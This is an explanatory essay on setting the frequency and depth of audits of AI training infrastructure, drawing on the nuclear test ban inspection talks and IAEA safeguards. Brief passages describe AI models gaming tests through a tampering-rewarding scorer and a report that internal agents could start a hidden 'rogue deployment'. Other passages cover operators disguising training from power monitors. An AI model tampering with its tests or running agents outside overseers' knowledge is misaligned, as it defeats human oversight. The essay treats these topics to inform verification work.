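# How often and how deeply to audit the infrastructure on which AI is trained

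## What is audited in AI training, and what frequency and depth mean

In an audit of AI training infrastructure, people from outside a developer examine the chips, data centres, software and records that the developer uses to train its models. Training sets a model's numerical parameters. A program gives the model text to predict or tasks to attempt, scores the result, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle a very large number of times. For the most capable models, known as frontier models, one training run can occupy thousands of specialised processors for months. A government may want to cap the size of these runs, or a company may promise to guard its models against theft. In both cases, someone without a stake in the answer has to be able to check whether the cap or promise is being kept. Whoever sets up these audits has to decide how often the auditors look and how much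 they see.

### What stands in and around a training cluster

The processors are accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, and most are graphics processors (GPUs). According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres load the power supply, training typically keeps thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months. The review also reports that one rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts.

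The simplest thing an auditor can do is count the chips. The count puts a ceiling on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and no test of a finished model can provide that ceiling. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a site holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and a run achieves 40% of that peak, thirty days of training use 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 10^25 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly that figure for the most powerful systems of that year. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly. Chips, however, are physical objects that can be counted, and a single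 company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

The network between the chips is another source of evidence. During training, each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results before any can continue. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe network taps, devices that would intercept this traffic so that a verifier could compare it with the work the operator has declared. They expect operators to find ways around both these devices and security features inside the chips until researchers make substantial progress on both.

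The same alternation is visible in the electricity supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that power rises while the chips compute and falls while they communicate, about once a second. In their simulations, the load has no such regular cycle during inference, when a model is answering users' requests. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings. The chip's own power readings would be easier to collect, but they are read by software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. A probe that belongs to the auditor avoids this problem but requires physical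 access to the machine. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and inference could become harder to distinguish as their computing patterns converge.

A power meter may show an auditor that training is going on, but not whose run it is or what it is for. For that, the auditor needs the job logs, which record which program ran on which chips and for how long. These logs are so large that an auditor will usually read only a sample. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) mentions a public set from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that contains 880,000 job records from six months of 2023, close to 4,800 a day. The logs become much more useful when compared with the meter readings and the chip count. If the declared jobs account for only four fifths of the computation the chips delivered, somebody has to explain the remaining fifth. In *Frontier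 AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this reconciliation "compute accounting" and warn that it is technically hard to do well.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's parameters saved at different moments of a training run. An auditor can use them to trace when a capability appeared and to test versions with few safeguards, which may do things that the released version refuses to do. Baker and colleagues also want verifiers to rerun parts of a declared workload on physically secured chips, naturally starting from a checkpoint. A rerun also requires the training code, which includes the environments, simulated tasks with automatic scoring on which a model practises. An auditor who reads the environments might find a scorer that rewards the model whenever its program passes a set of tests, even if the model tampered with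 the tests. Someone who only questions the finished model could miss the resulting bad habits if none of the questions happens to provoke them.

An audit can also cover the developer's internal monitoring of its models during training and use by staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how the company gave some employees a model for long-running tasks, saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and paused access. An outsider who saw only the evaluation results would have missed those failures. OpenAI has since been expanding its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes classifiers and automated investigators that track models' reasoning and tool use, and a rule that halts a process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An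 auditor can ask how many alerts there were, how many staff dismissed, and why.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by the part of it one examined. A developer keeps internal research models, customers' versions and tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor can be right about the public product while a riskier system runs elsewhere. The same error can occur in judging security, because a company may protect its public product well but its training servers badly, and a thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without any of the product's safeguards.

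### Audits, inspections and monitoring

An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims or compliance, using information that is not public. An inspection is a visit, or a physical examination of equipment, as part of an audit or under a treaty. Monitoring is the collection of evidence between inspections, using sensors, logs, cameras or satellites. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors install their own cameras in data centres, aimed at the chips, to make sure that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Using these cameras would be monitoring, but if they showed someone carrying out a server and an engineer came to find out why, the engineer's visit would be an inspection.

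Frequency is the number of audits or inspections in a given period. Depth is how much an auditor may see, copy, test and ask during each one. Scope is the range of sites, training runs, models and questions that an audit covers.

An audit can be frequent and very shallow. For example, an outside firm might run an automated test every day that confirms only that the model serving customers is still the one its staff examined in the spring. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated checks for the things that change fastest, such as a product's configuration, and a deep review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. For training runs and releases, which fall between these, they recommend reviews triggered by the events themselves.

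The work of METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, is at the other end. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR could hardly have reached that conclusion from the public products. Despite its depth, the exercise covered only one kind of risk, so it did not search for hidden training runs.

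An audit can in principle be both frequent and deep. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months, comes close to providing both. The obstacle is cost, which auditors usually limit by sampling.

### The sampling formula

Suppose that a fraction d of some set of items is in violation. The items might be chips, log entries or checkpoints. An auditor picks one at random and examines it, and the chance that it is a clean one is 1 − d. If the auditor makes n such checks, each independent of the others, the chance that every one of them lands on a clean item is (1 − d)^n. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

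1 − (1 − d)^n

If 1% of the chips at a site are in violation, say because someone has disabled the component that records their activity, the chance that 230 random checks miss every bad chip is 0.99^230, or about 0.10. The auditor therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. In general, the number of checks needed, n, is the logarithm of the acceptable chance of missing every bad chip divided by the logarithm of 1 − d, where d is the fraction of chips in violation.

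| Fraction in violation | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of checks, whereas detecting a violation one tenth the size takes ten times as many. The number hardly depends on the size of the site. An auditor needs about 230 checks whether the building holds 20,000 chips or 200,000, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. The equation for sampling chips from a limited stock corrects for larger samples.

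The formula also assumes that an auditor who picks a bad chip recognises it. If the examination catches tampering only half the time, the effective d is 0.5%, and the same 230 checks give a 68% chance of detecting a bad chip.

The assumption of independence is the other weak spot, and simulations by Kimpson and colleagues show how much it matters. When the operator does not try to hide training, their detector picks up at least 96% of runs from five minutes of power readings. Against the best disguise they found, it misses up to 73% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 windows, and 0.73^288 is effectively zero, so by the formula a day of metering should catch virtually every run, but the simulated detection rate for a full day is 87%. False alarms probably account for part of the gap. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent windows would flag an innocent site at least once on 94%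 of days, so a verifier who watches all day has to set a stricter threshold. Kimpson and colleagues hold false alarms to 0.1% per run. The windows are also unlikely to be independent, since a disguise that works at noon will often still work at one o'clock.

### What the formula cannot supply

Detection probability is the chance that auditors find a violation of a given size within a given time. Somebody has to choose the size, the time, and how high the probability should be, because the mathematics doesn't determine any of them.

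On a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would need nearly ten months to perform 10^25 operations at the speeds assumed earlier. Whether that is a grave breach or a nuisance depends on what a model trained with that much computation can do by then. This is a judgement about AI, and it may change from one year to the next.

How long inspectors have to catch a hidden training run depends on how many chips the operator has diverted. If the run takes ten months, inspectors who come every three months have a fair chance of stopping it, while those who come once a year may find a model already trained and copied elsewhere. If the operator has diverted 10,000 chips, the run is over in a month, and even quarterly visits may be too late. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early", meaning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that discovery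 is very likely, but they give no number for either.

A 90% chance of detection leaves a one in ten chance of missing the violation. A company that stands to lose its customers may be deterred by odds far below 90%. But a state might reasonably consider 90% too low if it thinks a rival could gain a decisive lead from one undetected training run.

### What audits cost, and who decides

Audits require money and scarce specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with limited access, lasting a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous access with specialised technical checks would cost several million dollars a year. They say these estimates are very rough.

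An audit takes staff time, because the developer's engineers have to answer questions and assemble records. It may also delay the training run. Every step of the run waits for the slowest chip, so removing servers for examination can hold up the whole cluster unless spare machines are ready. Monitoring also uses compute. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much, though it refers to the company's own system and not an outside audit.

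Developers are likely to object most to the exposure of their confidential information. Parameters, training data and security documents are all worth stealing, and an auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another. Confidentiality agreements and requiring auditors to work on the company's premises, on machines it controls, reduce the danger but do not remove it. The danger is greater between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information.

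The number of inspections could come from a calculation or a negotiation. On the first view, it follows from which violation must be detected, with what probability and by what deadline. On the second, it is a settlement between one side that wants assurance and another that wants to be left alone, and the calculation is at most an argument to use in the negotiation. Wasil and colleagues insist on early and reliable warning, but they expect a nation's willingness to accept invasive checks to depend on how much it distrusts its rivals and how seriously it takes the risks of AI. The dispute over three or seven inspections a year in the nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 seems, at first sight, to fit the second view much better.

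## The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. By March 1963 the Soviet government was offering two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the American government was asking for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty the three countries signed that August does not cover underground tests, which were the main reason for wanting inspections.

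### Why the experts wanted inspections

A bomb that explodes in the air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft and ground stations can collect far away. If the bomb explodes deep underground, the debris stays in the rock, and the only signal that travels any distance is a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides, so every seismograph should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so some seismographs first record a push and others a pull. But when the event is weak, background noise can hide the first movement, and a seismologist may then be unable to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

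In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference for the CIA, explains how they chose the size of the network. They agreed that recognising 90% of earthquakes as earthquakes required at least five stations to record a clear first movement. The Western scientists calculated that meeting this standard for explosions of one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, would take about 650 stations around the world, while the Soviet scientists proposed 100. The Western delegation then proposed a threshold of five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 stations on land by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet ones. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviet side accepted the Western figure. Between 15 and 20 of the stations would be in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30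 or more.

The Western scientists cut their proposed network by three quarters without any change in the seismology, because they decided they could accept missing more of the explosions below five kilotons.

Even so, each year the network would detect between 20 and 100 events of five kilotons or more that could be either earthquakes or bombs. The experts wanted inspectors to visit the sites of these events. Such visits are triggered inspections, made because monitoring has pointed to a possible violation. Scoville adds that inspectors would have to visit a random selection of weaker events too, so that nobody could feel safe testing below five kilotons.

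According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts expected each inspection team to search 40 to 80 square miles (roughly 100 to 200 square kilometres) for fresh tunnels, excavations and instruments. If suspicion was very strong, the team might have to drill hundreds of feet down for a sample of radioactive rock, because without one the host could always claim that there had been an earthquake.

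### From twenty inspections to seven

The experts did not fix a yearly number of inspections. If inspectors were to visit every doubtful event, the number would depend on how many there were, and the two sides soon disagreed about that. In January 1959 the United States presented new data from its underground tests of the previous autumn. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) records the Romanian delegate, Macovescu, saying that the new American estimate of unidentified earthquakes on land, at five kilotons or more, was at least ten times the old one. Soviet experts replied in December 1959 that the Americans were counting far too many earthquakes, and that the true worldwide total at the size in question was about 6,300 a year rather than 36,400.

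The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried to get round this argument. In February 1959 he proposed that the governments agree on a maximum number of inspections a year, a political settlement with no seismological finding behind it. The State Department disliked the idea. In *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower*, Herter (1959) drafted a reply for the president to send Macmillan, warning that accepting a limit would bring "ever-increasing pressure on us" to lower it until the inspections no longer deterred anybody. Herter also wanted to settle first how inspection teams would work and how fast they could leave.

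The Soviet government took up the idea of a quota, but the Americans objected, while Eisenhower was still president, that it wanted to set the number by bargaining rather than calculation. In a paper from the Eisenhower Library that ICAAD has put online, American officials reject a quota based on a "purely political decision" and insist on "scientific facts and detection capabilities".

In 1961 the Americans proposed between 12 and 20 inspections a year, under an "escalator formula" that would raise the number as suspicious seismic events increased. Gullion reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration* that staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, opposed the upper limit of 20.

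In 1962 the United States lowered its estimates of how many earthquakes the Soviet Union had. When it asked for 12 to 20 inspections, it believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 600 above magnitude 4.0. The new estimates were 40 and 170. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained the correction to a Senate subcommittee that summer, and Macovescu later read his testimony out in Geneva. According to the American statements that Macovescu quoted, the old figures came from records of 1932 to 1936 and contained an arithmetical error.

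This correction should have reduced the quota proportionally. If 12 to 20 inspections were right for 100 earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, the same proportion of 40 earthquakes is 5 to 8. Scaling the quota in the same way for the larger group, above magnitude 4.0, gives 3 to 6. The American figure of seven is within the first range, and the Soviet figure of three is at the bottom of the second.

Science explains much of the fall from 20 inspections, but not the last few steps. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke of eight to ten inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) is CIA director John McCone's note of his meeting with Foster on 6 February 1963. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. Official policy was still ten inspections, but Foster personally thought six would do. When Kennedy met his senior advisers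 twelve days later, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, put the number of suspicious events at about 60, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). He thought "6 or 8 to 10" inspections gave a high enough probability of preventing a significant test. According to the same notes, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said the Soviets would never go above five.

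By March the United States was proposing seven inspections. Charles Stelle, the American delegate in Geneva, called this a "forward move to meet the Soviet position". Nobody at the White House meeting seems to have claimed a seismological basis for choosing between six inspections and ten, and the choice was a matter of negotiation.

### The Soviet three

Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of its papers from the Kennedy years. By the summer of 1962 Soviet negotiators were refusing all inspections. In December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three. In July 1963 he withdrew this offer and again allowed none. None of these changes in the Soviet position coincided with a change in seismology,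 and at least one began with a misunderstanding. Dean had talked privately with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean and his aide maintained that he had said eight to ten.

Foster complained in January 1963 that since 1959 the United States had halved its requirement while the Soviet Union had never gone beyond three. Herter had predicted roughly this process, although he did not foresee that part of the reduction would correct an American mistake.

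### What three or seven inspections could catch

The notes give no figure for McNamara's "sufficiently high probability", but one can be reconstructed. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events in a year, six of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random. The first inspection misses with probability 54/60, the second with probability 53/59, and so on. Six is a reasonable number to try because, according to McCone's note, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore believed it would need six or eight tests to develop a fusion bomb of even limited effectiveness.

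Foster also thought that American intelligence might eliminate as many as half of his 40 to 50 unidentified events, which would leave about 25 or fewer in the best case. The table gives the chance that inspectors visit the site of at least one test.

| Inspections a year | One test among 60 events | Six tests among 60 events | One test among 25 events | Six tests among 25 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
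| 3 | 5% | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| 7 | 12% | 54% | 28% | 90% |
| 10 | 17% | 68% | 40% | 97% |
| 20 | 33% | 92% | 80% | 100% |

On these assumptions, whether seven inspections are enough depends mostly on how many tests the Soviets conduct and how many suspicious events there are to choose from. Seven inspections would probably miss a single test. Against a series of six tests, seven inspections among 25 suspicious events do about as well as 20 inspections among 60, so sorting earthquakes from possible explosions more accurately could replace nearly two thirds of the visits. But McCone pointed out to Foster that much of the intelligence came from intercepted communications, and that the Soviets could cut it off by laying land lines.

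Inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first rather than choose at random, and they might save some visits for later in the year. A violator would know this. Mathematicians first devised inspection games, which model this contest between inspector and violator, for the quota problem of the test ban.

If six of 60 events are tests, and inspectors who reach the right place recognise a test only half the time, seven inspections have a 31% chance of detecting at least one test, about the same as three perfect inspections.

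### "The number of what?"

Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, made much the same point at a press conference in March 1963. He said the debate about the number of inspections was highly theoretical as long as there was no satisfactory answer in Geneva to the question "the number of what?" The American answer was that if there were to be fewer inspections, each should go deeper. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Stelle argued on 13 March that with a quota in single digits, each inspection had to provide as much deterrence and confidence as possible.

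The United States proposed that each side choose which seismic events to inspect on the other's territory. The inspecting side would first have to submit data from at least four seismic stations showing where the event was, and state that it did not meet the agreed criteria for a natural event. Events more than 60 kilometres deep would not be eligible. An inspection quota of any size would be worth little if the host could choose the sites or refuse inspections, and in 1961 the Soviet side had insisted on a veto over inspections.

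The size of the search area had a more technical origin. Stelle asked for an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, at most 30 kilometres long. American negotiators had earlier talked of 700 to 800 square kilometres, because the United States had by then given up the international network of 1958 and agreed to rely on each country's own stations, which might locate an event less accurately. Weaker monitoring therefore made each inspection more intrusive. The area could have been smaller than 500, to judge from the notes of the White House meeting in February, where Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, seems to have suggested 500 for a circle and 300 for an ellipse.

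A team would have 20 to 28 inspectors. Fourteen of them, including the chief, would come from the other nuclear side, and the rest from countries outside both military alliances. They could fly low over the area, walk it, examine the ground beneath it and bring nearly all their own instruments. If they wanted to drill, they would have to announce it within five weeks. The host could send as many observers as there were inspectors. It could also exclude a sensitive defence installation. The inspecting side could then cancel the visit without using up one of its seven visits, and could treat abuse of the exclusion as grounds for leaving the treaty.

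Soviet negotiators understood that these terms could be traded against the quota, at least in principle. In January 1963 Semyon Tsarapkin asked Foster what it would take for the United States to lower the number if the two sides settled such points. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records Foster's answer that agreeing on a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections. Two weeks later the Soviet side ended these private talks after ten meetings. Stelle told the committee that the Soviet side had still not responded to the American terms by 13 March.

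### The unmanned stations

The private talks also dealt with automatic seismic stations, called "black boxes". Soviet and American scientists had endorsed the idea in September 1962 at a meeting of Pugwash, an international conference of scientists on arms control. The Soviet government saw the sealed instruments as a way to add evidence without admitting inspectors. Khrushchev suggested placing two or three on Soviet territory, and Kennedy replied that his scientists wanted many more. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that the boxes could not replace inspections because so little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union.

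A second dispute about numbers followed. In early February 1963 the American position was ten stations and the Soviet position was three. By March the Americans had come down to seven. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks recounts that the two sides exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise, which determines how weak a signal a station can pick up. But the technical case for a large number looks thin. The notes of the February meeting in the White House have "Wiesner says 0, AEC—0" on black boxes. The entry is terse, but it most likely means that neither the science adviser nor the Atomic Energy Commission considered the stations necessary. If so, the move from ten to seven was bargaining over stations that several of the American experts were ready to do without.

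The design was still clever. In 1958 Western scientists had rejected using existing Soviet stations because their records were so easy to falsify. Under the American plan of 1963, each unmanned station would have a sealed recorder inside and an identical one outside. The host's staff would collect the outside recording, perhaps once a week, and send it to an international commission. Staff from the commission and the other side would visit up to eight times a year to collect the sealed recording and service the instruments. The commission would get its data quickly and could later compare them with a copy the host had been unable to alter. The Soviet government would still have had to admit foreigners to maintain the equipment, possibly more often than it would have had to admit inspectors.

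### The argument over hidden explosions

All these numbers depended on how strong a signal a secret test would produce, and a violator had some control over that. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock less than one tightly enclosed by rock, so distant seismographs record a weaker signal. This effect, called cavity decoupling, is real, but how far anyone could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the construction work, whether the cavity would contain the explosion, and what other traces the work would leave.

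*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which applies the history of the test ban to AI, describes how both camps used this uncertainty. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to an evader and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating disqualified the treaty. Supporters stressed the difficulty of evasion and the consequences of being caught. The two sides disagreed partly about engineering but mostly about who should bear the burden of proof.

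The scientists who publicised ways of hiding tests worked at the American weapons laboratories and were led by Edward Teller. In *Unfinished Business*, Johnson (2009) argues that they designed their studies to undermine Eisenhower's initiative. Johnson spent years campaigning for a test ban, so her judgement of their motives calls for some caution. The effect is easier to establish. Eisenhower's officials could not answer the claim that a complete ban would be hard to verify, and in 1960 they offered a partial ban limited to tests they believed they could detect.

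The same disagreement continued under Kennedy, even over tests that didn't use special cavities. Foster told McCone that the Soviets could test up to one kiloton in granite, and between ten and twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, without much risk of detection. Foster's staff concluded that one test or a few might escape detection, but that a series large enough to be useful would not. McCone thought that with careful planning and several scattered sites, the Soviets could conduct a whole series undetected and learn something valuable. Both men had much the same evidence and were discussing residual uncertainty, the chance of an undetected violation that remains after all agreed checks.

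### The treaty of 1963

Talks resumed in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and Khrushchev immediately ruled out inspections of any kind. The negotiators turned to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the Americans and British had drafted the year before. They initialled it on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The American government had already started preparing underground tests of higher yield.

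The gap between three and seven inspections only partly explains why the talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The National Security Archive (2003) reports that pressure on both sides to continue testing also shaped the treaty. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow, thought that Khrushchev mainly wanted a treaty he could use to isolate China. If the two sides had settled on five inspections, they would still have had to agree on who chose the sites and how the teams worked, and the weapons laboratories would still have wanted to test. A partial ban let both governments avoid the inspection questions and a conflict with the laboratories.

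In 1963 the Soviet Union also quietly stopped objecting to photographic satellites, although it had shot down an American spy plane three years earlier and satellites could photograph almost as much. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* suggests the most likely reason is that Soviet leaders realised satellites would be just as useful to them. It probably helped that American officials refused to discuss publicly what their satellites could photograph. The Soviet government thus accepted regular observation of its whole territory in the same year that it refused a handful of visits.

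### Was the number a political judgement?

Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that technical capability alone cannot settle what counts as adequate verification. In Daley's summary of her argument, evidence narrows the range of plausible answers, since instruments have detection limits and false alarms have measurable rates, and political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Daley himself describes both the Soviet figure of three inspections a year and the American figure of seven as political judgements of this kind.

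However, one can argue that the gap between the two governments narrowed because the Americans lowered their figure in response to new evidence, as a scientific approach demands. According to a memorandum in the Hoover Institution's collection, Foster told his colleagues that findings from Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting tests, held "some hope for modification" of the American position. Fisher wrote to the *Washington Post* in March 1963 that the Soviet Union had two and a half times fewer earthquakes than the American government had believed, and that the government had become better at recognising them.

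That is true, and it counts against the view that the numbers were nothing but haggling, but it fits the rest of the record less well. When the American estimate of unidentified earthquakes rose at least tenfold in 1959, the demand for inspections did not rise in proportion. The United States also offered the same quota of seven for its own territory, which, as Macovescu pointed out, has about three times as many earthquakes as the Soviet Union. He said the Americans should accept 21 inspections if seven was right for the Soviet Union, or ask for only two or three there if seven was right for the United States. His own government was hardly neutral, but he was correct that equality between the parties is a political principle unrelated to seismology.

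The most important change was in what inspections had to detect. In August 1962 the American delegate argued in Geneva that even one secret test could be valuable. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that he would insist on a treaty under which the United States could detect a series of tests. In the table above, seven inspections among 60 events have a 12% chance of detecting a single test and a 54% chance of detecting a series of six, so the change made a small quota far easier to defend. The change was partly a military judgement about how much a country learns from one explosion, and McCone, who saw the same reports, did not share that judgement.

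The American case therefore supports Gallagher's thesis, though science played a large role. Seismologists lowered the defensible range from 12–20 inspections to between three and eight. Within that range, the choice depended on which violation mattered, how much risk was tolerable and what Khrushchev might sign. There is no sign that anybody derived the Soviet figure from a detection requirement.

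### A score for thirty-one agreements

One negotiation is weak evidence for a general claim. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) examined 31 arms control agreements in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament to see whether states arrange stronger verification for more dangerous weapons, as they would if necessity determined the terms.

Their Composite Verification Intensity Score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Two others have a weight of 1.5: how automatically inspections begin, without room for delay or refusal, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means (the satellites and other equipment a state uses to observe from outside) have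 lower weights.

Treaties on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.82, while the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scores 36.47, above the high-risk average. START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF treaty (53.74) score highest, and all three are agreements between Washington and Moscow on nuclear weapons or missiles. The INF treaty scores almost 35 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention, two and a half times the average gap between the risk groups, though both deal with means of mass killing.

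Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry. Two rivals with equal capabilities and an equal interest in checking each other could both demand thorough verification, which is harder among many countries. This explanation fits the treaties of the 1980s and later, but it fits the test ban talks less well. The main parties were the same two rivals, yet the demand for inspections came overwhelmingly from one of them. Equal power was evidently not enough while one side regarded secrecy as part of its defence.

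The score deserves some scepticism. The figure of 13.97 depends on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they provide an interactive tool that lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking shifts. Some of the results are odd. The Antarctic Treaty gives its parties' observers free access to every station at any time, yet it scores 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The score also measures only provisions on paper, not the chance that inspectors would catch a violator.

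The six variables do not include the number of inspections a year, so two test ban treaties that differed only in allowing three or seven inspections a year would receive the same score. The data also cannot be used to measure how often a demand for verification prevents an agreement, because the database contains only agreements that states reached, which excludes the comprehensive ban of 1963.

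## Nuclear safeguards and the replacement of visits by sensors

In March 1971, nearly fifty states agreed on a ceiling for routine inspection of civil nuclear plants, eight years after the United States and the Soviet Union gave up trying to agree on a number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from power stations, laboratories and fuel plants to bombs. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. Later in the 1970s it adopted technical goals for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon, and it has had to pursue these goals without exceeding the ceiling.

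### A ceiling written as a formula

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for the agreements between the Agency and these states. It measures inspection in person-days. A person-day is up to eight hours that one inspector spends at a plant, and 300 person-days make a person-year. It measures material in effective kilograms, which reflect how useful the material is for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which is the share of the uranium that is the isotope uranium-235. So 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% count as 81 effective kilograms, and 100 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4%, count as 0.16.

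In the table, E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

| Type of plant | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days |
| Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
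| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

A factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium might hold 400 kilograms of it and process 2,500 kilograms a year. E is then 2,500, its square root is 50, and the ceiling is 1,500 person-days, or five person-years. Keeping one inspector there around the clock takes three shifts a day, or 1,095 person-days a year, which would leave the Agency about 400. A factory with only 100 kilograms would get 300 person-days by the formula, but the floor raises its ceiling to 450. East Germany's agreement, printed in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), has the same formula.

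The Agency may pool the allowances of all the plants of one type in a country. Ten power reactors give it 500 person-days, which it can spread unevenly, although the state can ask for consultations if it thinks the inspectors are concentrating unduly on one plant. The Agency must stay as far below this ceiling as it can. The model agreement lists criteria for setting the actual effort, including the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, and technical progress such as random sampling. Avenhaus, Gupta and Kraemer, in *Application of Criteria in a Safeguards System*, proposed giving each plant weighted points for these criteria and reducing its inspections accordingly. That would make the reductions consistent, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

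### Who wanted it low

Under the Agency's previous system, from 1965, the more material a reactor had, the more visits it could receive, up to 12 a year. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors had a right of access at all times. The industrial states that were giving up nuclear weapons did not want that right to extend across their whole nuclear industry. West Germany was competing for reactor exports with American and British firms, whose governments would keep their weapons and had no obligation to admit inspectors. Japan was building nuclear plants at home. Both countries worried that inspections would interrupt production and that inspectors might take trade secrets. West Germany had made minimal inspection one of its aims as early as 1967, and its wishes mattered because much of the treaty's purpose was to keep the country from getting the bomb.

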